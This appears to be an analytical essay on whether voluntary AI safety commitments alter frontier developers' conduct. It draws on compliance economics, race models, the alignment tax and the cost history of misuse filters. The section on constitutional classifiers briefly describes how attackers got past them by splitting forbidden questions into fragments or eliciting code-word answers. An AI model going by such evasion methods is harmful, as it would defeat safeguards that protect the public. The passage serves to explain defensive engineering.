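# Do safety commitments change what AI developers do? Incentives, compliance costs, certification and regulation

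## What a safety commitment is and what counts as changed behaviour

A safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer, made to a government or independently, to follow a stated safety procedure. Typical procedures are testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, guarding it against theft, and holding it back if the risks turn out too high. Most commitments come from frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and includes voluntary commitments because they are the mechanism in operation for the most capable systems. If that is right, the governance of those systems depends heavily on whether the commitments change what developers do.

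In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight pledges at the White House on testing, security and public reporting. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces them from the official fact sheet. Nine more companies signed later. In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 organisations promised to define what level of risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. They also promised to publish safety frameworks, documents in which a developer names dangerous capabilities and says what it will do if a model reaches them. Each company writes its own framework and can revise it. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full text. The most recent commitment is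 an accord that President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest.

### Values, contracts, certificates and legal duties

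A safety commitment is a company's statement that it will do a specific thing, so an outsider can in principle find out if the company didn't do it. A statement of values, such as "we take safety seriously", describes what a company cares about without specifying what it will do, so no observable act would contradict it.

Real documents mix broad principles with specific commitments. When House Speaker Mike Johnson presented the 2026 accord, he called it "a statement of principles" and, in the same remark, a set of voluntary commitments (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The 2023 pledges include a vague promise to work on "protecting children" and an easily checked promise to bring AI systems into existing bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws.

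*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough measure of how much of the 2023 text is vague. The researchers set out to score all 16 signatories but found nothing in the text to settle when a company had done enough, so they wrote their own criteria, 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed in 363 of 480 cases, about 76 per cent. Some of the disagreement came from patchy company documents, but the researchers also attributed much of it to ambiguous wording. That much disagreement over whether companies had met their promises suggests that part of the text is probably a statement of values.

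Unlike a contract, which each party can enforce in court, the White House pledges give nobody a legal claim and carry no penalty for non-compliance. Trump called the 2026 accord "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced mechanism for enforcing it.

A certificate is a statement by an outside body, usually after an audit, that a firm or product already meets a standard, whereas a commitment is a promise about what the firm will do. The signatories' promise to engage an external auditor is therefore a commitment, even if the auditor's work later supports a certificate.

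A legal duty applies whether or not the firm agreed to it, and a firm that ignores it faces an expected penalty equal to the size of the penalty times the probability that someone imposes it. A law can require the same thing as a commitment, such as a test for biological weapons risks, and the two then differ mainly in what happens to a firm that skips the test. The 2023 signatories said they would follow their pledges until regulation on the same issues came into force, and the 2026 accord leaves open the possibility that governments may later turn its steps into law.

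Commitments also differ in when they apply. Some apply at once, like the 2023 pledge to test systems before release. Others are conditional. The Seoul signatories, for example, promised to hold a model back only if its risks cross a threshold and no safeguard can bring them back below it. A company can keep a conditional promise for years without doing anything, because the cost of keeping it comes only when the condition is met.

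### Four outcomes

Finding out whether a commitment changed behaviour requires comparing what the developer did with what it promised and with what it would have done without the promise. Once a commitment is due or nearly due, these two comparisons have four possible outcomes.

The developer may keep its promise and act differently because of it. Suppose a company has no plan to let outsiders test its next model, then signs a pledge and delays the release by three weeks to let them test it. Governments that collect pledges hope for this outcome, but it is the hardest to demonstrate because part of the evidence concerns what the company would have done without the pledge.

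A developer may also keep a promise by doing what it would have done anyway. The law firm Slaughter and May noted in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies behind the 2023 pledges would already test their models before release. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), observed that companies already take some of the steps in the 2026 accord in some form, or had promised them before. Wang and colleagues found that all 16 signatories reported what their models can do, and they attribute this to the market. That is plausible, because a company that sells a model has good reason to advertise its abilities. Several companies earned full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they made no models that produce either. A promise to do what a company already does can still matter later,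 if the practice becomes burdensome and the company would otherwise drop it.

A third possibility is that the developer breaks its promise. Clear cases are rarer than one might expect, partly because few promises come with a date. At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. Whether they broke their promise or were only late in keeping it depends on what they had agreed to deliver and by when.

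Finally, the developer may rewrite the promise before it applies. For example, a safety framework might rule out releasing a model with a certain hacking ability unless a certain safeguard is in place. If a new model comes close to that ability before the safeguard is ready, the company can publish a new version of the framework with a higher threshold, and it will never have broken the version in force. The Seoul commitments leave room for this by saying that the signatories' approaches "may evolve in the future", provided that they publish the change and their reasons. A decent argument for such a clause is that the science of measuring these risks is young, and a threshold from 2024 may turn out to be badly drawn. So a revision is not in itself a sign of bad faith, but it is more suspicious if the new version is weaker and appears just as the old one was about to restrict the developer.

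A plain tally of kept and broken promises would lump the first two outcomes together and miss the last one altogether.

### Additional effect and selection effect

A commitment's additional effect is the part of a firm's conduct that would not have happened without the commitment. Nobody can observe this effect directly, because nobody can see how a firm that signed would have behaved if it hadn't. Researchers estimate that behaviour instead, usually by looking at similar firms that did not sign.

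In an invented example, a government starts a voluntary programme, a set of rules that firms can choose to join, to reduce factory pollution. After five years the members have cut their pollution by 20 per cent, and officials call the programme a success. But non-members have cut theirs by 25 per cent over the same period, perhaps because fuel prices pushed the whole industry towards cleaner machinery. With non-members as a comparison group, the members' cut no longer suggests that the programme worked.

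It would be too quick to conclude that the programme did harm. Members may have differed from non-members before anyone joined, and a difference that comes from who joins, and not from what joining does, is a selection effect. The gap between the groups is the sum of the two:

gap = additional effect + selection effect

The additional effect is the members' actual cut minus the cut they would have made without the programme. The selection effect is that hypothetical cut minus the non-members' cut. The two effects add up to the gap between members and non-members, which in the example is 20 − 25 = −5 percentage points. If the members would have managed only 15 per cent on their own, the additional effect is +5 and the selection effect is −10, so the programme worked but attracted laggards. If they would have managed 22 per cent on their own, the additional effect is −2 and the selection effect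 is −3, and membership perhaps served as an excuse for doing less. The published figures are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires further evidence, such as the members' record before they joined or a comparison with non-members of the same size, trade and earlier trend.

Selection can also make a commitment look more effective than it is. Wang and colleagues found that the seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 per cent on average, against 45 per cent for the eight that signed that September. The two extra months can hardly explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring ended. The researchers suspect the first group's business practices already fitted the pledges better.

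### Why the AI case is hard to measure

Only 16 companies signed the White House pledges, 16 organisations signed at Seoul in 2024, and six companies signed the 2026 accord, with much overlap between the groups. In groups this small, a change of leadership at one company can shift the average. Rost concedes a similar limit for a sample of six governance arrangements, which can reveal patterns but not establish causes.

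There are also few developers to compare signatories with, because most of the obvious candidates have signed something. xAI did not sign the White House commitments in 2023 but signed at Seoul, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. All 16 companies in the study by Wang and colleagues are signatories, so their scores cannot show how a frontier developer behaves without a pledge.

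Comparing the same company before and after it signed mixes any effect of the commitment with the effects of changes in the models, the public mood and the law over the same years. Some of the promised conduct also predates the promise. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* called on leading developers to publish safety frameworks "unless they have already done so", and a framework published before the summit cannot be an effect of commitments made there. The White House scores have a similar problem. The automated part of the researchers' search covered company actions since the beginning of 2023, six months before the first signature, so a practice older than the pledge could earn a point.

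Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, so a zero may mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work without publishing it. Only one of the eight pledges was a promise to report publicly, and companies sometimes have good reason to withhold details. For example, a detailed description of how a company protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could help someone steal the model and run it. The researchers propose that signatories report what they did about each pledge, for instance after six months, and say whether the pledge changed what they did. That would help, although outsiders would still be relying on the company's own account.

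Some cases provide better evidence that a commitment changed behaviour. If a developer delays a profitable release, its published rule required the delay, and a rival with no such rule went ahead with its own release, the commitment is at least a plausible cause of the delay.

### Compliance and lower risk

Compliance means doing what the commitment says, which may or may not make anyone safer. Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, break into computers and copy itself. It runs all the tests on schedule and brings in outside experts. The results are alarming, but the company files them and releases the model unchanged on the date it had already advertised. It has fully kept its promise, yet the public is no safer than if nobody had run the tests.

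*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, pointed out that the 2023 pledges contained nothing explicit on how the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, would affect the decision to release it. The pledges also did not specify whether senior managers had to see the results before release, or whether outside experts would test the final version or an earlier one that might still change.

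The Seoul commitments narrowed the gap. Signatories promised to go ahead with a model only if they judge that the risk remaining after safeguards is below their thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and assesses the risk itself, with some outside input, so a company with generous thresholds can comply with little effort. The 2026 accord requires the internal team and the board committee to make sure the company fixes the problems they find, but none of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, is a rule about when to hold a model back.

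A company can also break a commitment without endangering anyone, for example by skipping a promised test because it has decided to scrap the model. And a company can be scored as compliant while the danger remains. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-protection organisations, although they also note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. To treat all 16 companies alike, they deliberately credited each one for steps in the right direction, regardless of what else it did.

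The gravest harms that AI safety commitments address, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, are rare or have never happened, so researchers cannot use a fall in their number as evidence that a commitment worked. With factory pollution, by contrast, they can measure whether a compliant firm emits less. Any claim that an AI safety commitment lowered the risk of the gravest harms has to rest on how good the company's tests and safeguards are, and on whether it acts on what it finds.

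## When following a safety procedure pays the developer

A commitment changes what a developer does only if it changes the developer's reasons for acting, and many of a company's reasons are financial. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974, first published in 1968) treats lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice. The economist Gary Becker assumed that a person offends if offending has a higher expected value than the best other use of the same time and resources. On this view, offenders need not have unusual motives, because they may simply face different costs and benefits from other people. Becker meant the analysis to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery, and it applies easily to a company deciding whether to skip a safety test.

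In this account, a risk-neutral offender considers only the expected penalty, so a 10 per cent chance of a fine of 1,000 deters as much as a certain fine of 100. Catching offenders takes police and courts, while raising the fine costs society almost nothing, so the cheapest way to deter risk-neutral offenders is to catch very few and fine them heavily. Becker noted that harsh punishments can make judges and juries unwilling to convict. Fines on companies are also limited by what the company can pay.

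### The compliance condition

Take a developer that cares only about profit and is neutral about risk. Following a safety procedure has a compliance cost C, which covers everything the developer gives up by following it, from staff time to a later release. Compliance pays if

C ≤ s × q × L + p × (F + R) + M

L is the total loss that an accident would cause, whoever suffers it, and q is the amount by which the procedure lowers the accident's probability. The developer bears a share s of that loss, for example through lawsuits. If it skips the procedure, it has a probability p of being caught, in which case it pays a fine F and suffers a loss of reputation R. M is the profit from the extra sales that safety brings. The right-hand side is the total the developer can expect to lose by skipping the procedure.

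The developer's share of the expected loss, s, is usually well below 1. The rest is an externality, a harm that falls on people other than the firm that causes it. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) gives the textbook example of a factory that pollutes a river. The factory pays nothing for the damage to fisheries downstream, so it has no profit motive to stop.

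In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain why a developer may not bear all the losses from an AI accident. Bias in software that assesses defendants before trial mostly harms the defendants, who didn't buy the software. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, are so diffuse that a court would struggle to hold any one company liable. Future generations can't penalise today's companies for harming them. A big enough disaster would also cost more than the company could pay, and if it can't lose more than that, it has little reason to care whether the accident costs ten times its assets or a thousand times.

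Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats this, for frontier developers, as a question of whether they could pay about $20 billion in damages, all or most of which insurers could feasibly cover. If an accident cost $50 billion and a developer's assets and insurance totaled $20 billion, they could cover only 40% of the damage, so s could not exceed 0.4 whatever a court ordered.

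### A worked example

Suppose a safety procedure costs a developer 100 (all amounts are invented and in millions of dollars). An accident would cost society 50,000, and the procedure lowers its probability by 0.004. The developer would bear a tenth of the loss. If it skips the procedure, it has an even chance of being caught, which would bring a fine of 1 and a loss of reputation worth 60. Following the procedure brings in extra sales worth 10.

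The procedure costs 100 and prevents an expected loss of 0.004 × 50,000 = 200, so society gains from it. The developer's own benefit is 0.1 × 200 + 0.5 × (1 + 60) + 10 = 60.5, which is less than the cost, so the developer skips the procedure.

| Change, with everything else as before | Developer's benefit | Cost | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5 | 100 | No |
| Detection is certain (p = 1) | 91 | 100 | No |
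| The fine rises from 1 to 100 | 110 | 100 | Yes |
| The developer bears 40 per cent of the loss (s = 0.4) | 120.5 | 100 | Yes |
| The procedure costs half as much | 60.5 | 50 | Yes |

Even certain detection doesn't make compliance worthwhile here, because a developer that is caught loses only 61 and would have to lose 70. However, detection and fines each make the other more effective. With a 50% chance of detection, the fine has to reach 80 before compliance is worthwhile, but with certain detection a fine of 10 is enough. Whether spending on inspectors is a good investment therefore depends on how heavily the firms they catch are penalized.

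In the example, the 2026 White House accord, with its external auditors and no announced penalty, would correspond to raising p to 1 and lowering F to zero, which gives 90 and still falls short. Even 90 may be too high, because Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that the accord does not require companies to publish audit results, and a bad result that stays private does little to a company's reputation. With a large enough R, following the procedure would pay, so the result depends heavily on how much reputation is worth to these companies.

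### Adding a rival

So far the compliance cost has been a fixed number, but when the developer has a competitor, the cost also includes the business it loses if the competitor skips the procedure and releases first. The table below gives the profits of two firms, again in invented units.

| | Firm B complies | Firm B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A complies** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 12 |
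| **Firm A skips** | A earns 12, B earns 4 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to follow a safety procedure or skip it. If B complies, A earns 12 by skipping and 10 by complying. If B skips, A earns 6 by skipping and 4 by complying. Skipping earns A 2 more in either case, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had complied. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a collective action problem.

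If each firm must pay a penalty of 3 for skipping the procedure, the 12 falls to 9 and the 6 to 3, so complying is better whatever the other firm does. Any penalty above 2 has this effect. The firms respond to the expected penalty, so if a regulator catches only half of all violations, the fine has to exceed 4. Both firms have reason to welcome such a rule, since it raises each firm's profit from 6 to 10 and neither pays the fine. But the rule has to bind both. If it binds only A, perhaps because B is in another country, A complies and earns 4, less than the 6 it earned without the rule.

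Competition can sometimes encourage safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models several firms that build services on one provider's language model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. Each agency pays for its chatbot's mistakes, so extra safety training lowers its costs and lets it take business from the others. As a result, each agency invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because its fees capture only part of the benefit that a safer model gives the agencies. Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors and leaves out catastrophes. It reasonably describes cases where the firm that neglects safety bears the resulting losses, but the low value of s rules this out for the largest accidents.

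### When trust is enough

A penalty is one way out of the two-firm problem. Askell and colleagues looked for others by asking when a firm would comply simply because it expects the other to do so. Let t be the probability that A gives to B's complying. A should comply if its expected profit from complying is the higher one:

t × 10 + (1 − t) × 4 > t × 12 + (1 − t) × 6

With these numbers the left side is always smaller by 2, so A does better by skipping however much it trusts B. If a firm skipping alone would earn 9 instead of 12, perhaps because its own accident could wipe out its winnings, A does best by doing whatever B does. A should then comply if t is above two thirds.

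Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that favour cooperation. The first is more trust, and the other four change the profits. In this example, changing any one of four profits by one unit lowers the required trust from two thirds to one half. Joint compliance could earn 11 (shared upside), a firm that complies alone could keep 5 (low exposure), skipping alone could earn only 8 (low advantage), or joint skipping could earn only 5 (shared downside). Liability and customers who pay more for safe products matter in this framework because they change these profits, and evidence about a firm's intentions matters because it changes t.

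Which table fits AI is disputed. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, like the second table. Some company leaders have described their preferences similarly. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked if he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. If they meant it, their problem is closer to a lack of assurance that others will pause than to a temptation to keep racing when others pause, and verification would help more than it would in the first table. However, such statements are easy to make, and a leader whose real preferences matched the first table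 would have every reason to make them.

Askell and colleagues concede that their table is crude. Real firms can comply partially, and a firm can underinvest in safety without deciding to. Others may also be unable to tell whether it has kept an agreement. This is a serious difficulty, given how often Wang and colleagues' two scorers disagreed about the White House pledges. But firms deal with each other repeatedly, so one that cheats can expect retaliation. A table that models a single interaction therefore probably makes cooperation look harder than it is.

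### How the number of racers and their information matter

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team can gain a lot by cutting precautions when μ is small, whereas capability mostly decides the race when μ is large.

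A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards other teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety level slightly becomes a little more likely to win, but it also raises the risk of disaster in the one case out of n where it would have won anyway. As n grows, a team is less likely to be the one whose precautions matter, so it loses less by cutting them. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of μ/(e × n), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and more enmity both make the outcome more dangerous.

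Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. For e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the risk here because a team that learns it is weak compensates by taking fewer precautions, and a leader that sees a close rival also takes fewer. However, full information can be safer than private information when enmity (e) and the importance of skill (μ) are both low. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut back on precautions and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the risk is about 2 per cent for two teams and 0.5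 per cent for five.

Models from 2026 mostly agree on how the number of competitors affects safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting an industry into more firms shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them.

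They agree much less about information. Teams in the 2013 model choose once and cannot respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of a safety threshold, which itself advances at a steady speed g, measured against a maximum development speed of 1. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. What the firms do depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how dangerous it is to race from the threshold:

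- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace together, and racing is an equilibrium.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, keeping to a safe pace is an equilibrium and all-out racing no longer is.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both firms would prefer the safe pace, but neither can bring it about alone. Fear of setting off a race can keep each firm from speeding up. That threat is weaker if firms can hide their most advanced models for a while, because a firm that speeds up can then build a lead before the other responds. At intermediate risk, the safe pace lasts only if this delay is short enough. Openness about internal models therefore helps in this setting, where firms can react to what they learn.

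In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is irreversible, Fudenberg and Koh find that faster detection of whether a rival has stopped can at first make matters worse at intermediate levels of trust. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped has a reason to wait and stop second. Stopping at once becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is fast enough.

### What one careful developer can achieve

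A developer that keeps a costly promise may still lower the total risk, even if others don't keep theirs. Gan estimates the reduction using a model of three AI companies. Each company divides its computing power among research, safety and customers. A catastrophe at one company destroys the value of all three. Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize.

Each company asks whether one more month of delay is worthwhile. The answer depends on how much the month lowers the cumulative hazard, roughly the total chance of catastrophe. A company in the race accepts the delay only if the reduction is at least

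N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of companies, r the monthly discount rate, π the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ a measure of how strongly a head start improves the odds. With Gan's numbers this comes to 8.3 per cent a month. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 points, the externality (each company counts only a third of the hazard it creates) for another 0.5, and the contest for the prize for 7.5. Under a common rule that binds all three, only the 0.25 remains.

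In Gan's main scenario, the race lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent probability of ending in catastrophe. A rule that applies to every company lengthens the race to 69 months and lowers the probability to 6 per cent. If only one company adopts the same restraint, its rivals slow down only partly and the probability falls to 57 per cent, about 27 per cent of the reduction under the common rule. Gan also tries raising the share of computing power that every company devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, without limiting speed. The probability of catastrophe then falls to about 54 per cent, because the companies race faster and cancel part of the gain.

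These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set κ so that racing companies would devote half their computing power to research, and that choice largely determines how important the contest looks. The common rule is also drastic, leaving 0.06 per cent of computing power for research. If the rule can delay the companies by at most 12 months, the probability falls only to 47 per cent. I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

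### Where the assumptions are weak

Most of these models assume a race with a large prize for the winner. According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), existing work concentrates on such cases, but shared safety benchmarks and joint testing could make development less of a race. Askell and colleagues note that late entrants to a market often do better than the pioneers because they can learn from the pioneers' research and mistakes. A developer loses less by taking time over safety when the advantage of being first is smaller.

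The compliance condition also treats a company as a single decision-maker. Suppose a manager's bonus depends on launching a model by June, while any accident would happen years later and hurt the shareholders. Following the procedure may then benefit the company but not the manager who decides whether to follow it. Conversely, a company could follow a procedure that doesn't benefit it because its engineers refuse to release something they consider dangerous.

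Leaders may also value safety for its own sake. Askell and colleagues call the company that cares only about profit a "worst case scenario" and do not find it plausible. In the worked example, outsiders bear 180 of the expected loss of 200, and complying would leave the developer 39.5 worse off. If its leaders counted each dollar of harm to outsiders as a 22-cent loss to the company, they would follow the procedure. Lenox doubts that such generosity lasts, because shareholders tend to replace altruistic managers and competitors with lower costs drive out their firms, though he allows an exception for closely held companies whose owners accept lower returns.

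Concern for safety can make a race worse. A leader who believes that only their own company can be trusted with powerful AI will see a rival's success as nearly a disaster. This attitude counts as high enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where it leads a team to cut its own precautions.

The hardest number to know is q. In the worked example, society gains from the procedure if q is above 0.002, but complying is profitable for the developer only once q reaches about 0.012. Nobody can measure q precisely enough to tell those two values apart when the catastrophe has no precedent. Expert opinion helps little. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe are 5 to 10 per cent, far below the 75 per cent of the main scenario. A developer that sincerely believes q is 0.001 will skip the procedure and think society is better off for it. An outsider who sees only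 that the procedure was skipped can't tell this developer from one that accepts the figure of 0.004 but ignores other people's losses.

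## The argument that safety procedures must be cheap to be followed

Some AI safety researchers conclude from this arithmetic that a safety procedure must be cheap for developers to follow it.

1. A developer follows a safety procedure only when doing so pays.
2. Most of the benefit of safety goes to people outside the company.
3. Competition makes every delay and every loss of performance more expensive.
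4. So developers will widely follow a procedure only if it costs little compared with what they would lose by skipping it.

The conclusion follows almost entirely from the premise that developers do only what pays, which restates the compliance condition. The premises about outsiders and competition matter because they explain why following safety procedures is expensive for developers and skipping them is cheap. Anyone who concludes that the solution is to make the procedures cheaper also assumes that nobody will make skipping them more expensive. That assumption is not among the listed premises, and it is easier to doubt than they are.

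### The alignment tax

The argument draws heavily on the idea of an alignment tax. In *Alignment Tax*, markovial defines this as the extra money, developer time or computing power needed to ensure that an AI system is aligned (roughly, that it tries to do what people want), along with any performance lost, compared with building an unaligned system. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. At the other extreme, aligning a system makes it useless, so developers must choose between an unaligned system and none. Most people expect the tax to fall between these extremes.

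Wiktionary dates the phrase *alignment tax* to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano. Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about it in the 2017 essay *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax. Companies and governments can become willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce it until developers accept it without much persuasion. The argument that safety procedures must be cheap includes only the second approach.

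In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds. A performance tax is how much worse the aligned model performs than the unaligned one. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, such as researchers' time and payments to people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a trained model into one aligned well enough to release.

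Leike proposed measuring the performance tax by the extra computing power an aligned model needs to match an unaligned one. If the aligned model has to produce two answers to every question and keep the better one, the tax is 100 per cent. If it has to produce four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it uses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the computing power, a tax of 30 per cent. (Leike gives 40 per cent, which counts the first of the four answers as an extra.) He thought that even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He conceded that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

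### What a procedure costs

Compliance cost covers more than the alignment tax. A safety commitment may require a company to guard its model weights, let in outside testers or publish reports, none of which changes how the model behaves. These costs are measured in different units, and published figures for them are incomplete.

Staff may be the largest direct expense. In late 2026 Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models' abilities to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). At an assumed $1 million per person per year, this would cost $100 million a year, not counting the improvements those people would otherwise have made. Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost roughly 5 to 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3, the model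 it was built on. Most of that effort would have been the same for a model ten times larger, so the percentage should fall as models grow, unless developers choose to do more of this work.

Testing by outsiders looks cheap by comparison. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a safety filter and estimated that participants spent about 4,700 hours on it. At an assumed $200 an hour, that time would cost less than $1 million.

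The effect of a delay is harder to estimate, because it depends on what rivals do meanwhile. Leike recalled that OpenAI took about nine months to align GPT-3. By the time he wrote, the company could produce a good model in three months because it could reuse data and code. Three months can still be a long time, since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

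Lost performance includes the requests that a safeguard refuses by mistake. A chemistry teacher who can't get an answer about a household cleaner may switch to another company's model, and the first company loses a customer even though its model's test scores haven't changed. Disclosure is also risky, because a report that names a danger gives competitors information and gives a later plaintiff evidence that the company knew about it.

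### How misuse filters became cheaper

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best-documented case of a falling compliance cost. They are smaller AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers, and block exchanges that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards on most questions in a field.

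Sharma and colleagues reported that the 2025 version added 23.7 per cent to the computing power needed to run the model and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a system that flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic. Some of those requests were presumably dangerous, so the share wrongly refused was smaller.

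The computation needed for the safeguards rose at first, then fell in steps. Attackers had learned to hide a forbidden question by splitting it into fragments, or to have the model answer in code words that looked harmless without the question. The team responded with a filter that reads each answer together with the request. It caught more attacks but required 50% more computation. The team then put a smaller filter in front of it, which reads everything and passes about a tenth of the traffic to the larger one. Finally, the team added linear probes, simple detectors that read the main model's internal activity. The model has already computed that activity, so the probes need almost no extra computation.

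| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attack queries |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 18.7 |
| Filter that reads request and answer together | 150 | 8.9 |
| Small filter first, large filter for suspicious cases | 28 | 8.8 |
| The same two stages with probes | under 4 | fewest of the four |

If the 2025 design still used extra computing power equal to 23.7 per cent of the model's own, the last system uses a little under 1 per cent. This estimate is rough because the experiments used different models. But the filter's computing requirement clearly fell from well above the 10 per cent that Leike thought might be prohibitive to well below it, and the filter became harder to defeat. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a universal jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all the test questions.

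What a company will tolerate depends partly on the available alternatives. The 2025 paper described a 23.7 per cent overhead as compatible with practical deployment. The 2026 paper, also from Anthropic, said that the same overhead and refusal rate had limited the earlier system's viability.

The history also complicates the claim that safety procedures must be cheap before developers will follow them. Sharma and colleagues noted that they did the work as part of the commitments in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had promised safeguards before it had cheap ones, and the promise gave it a reason to look for them. Anthropic might have built the filters anyway, since no company wants its product to have helped with a chemical attack. Still, compliance may take longer to become cheap if no rule requires it until then, because engineers have less reason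 to reduce the cost.

Misuse filters had come to need less computing power, but more capable models required better ones, and waiting for them delayed releases. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters improved. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the filters were not yet good enough for more capable models.

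### What laws cost, and how good the forecasts are

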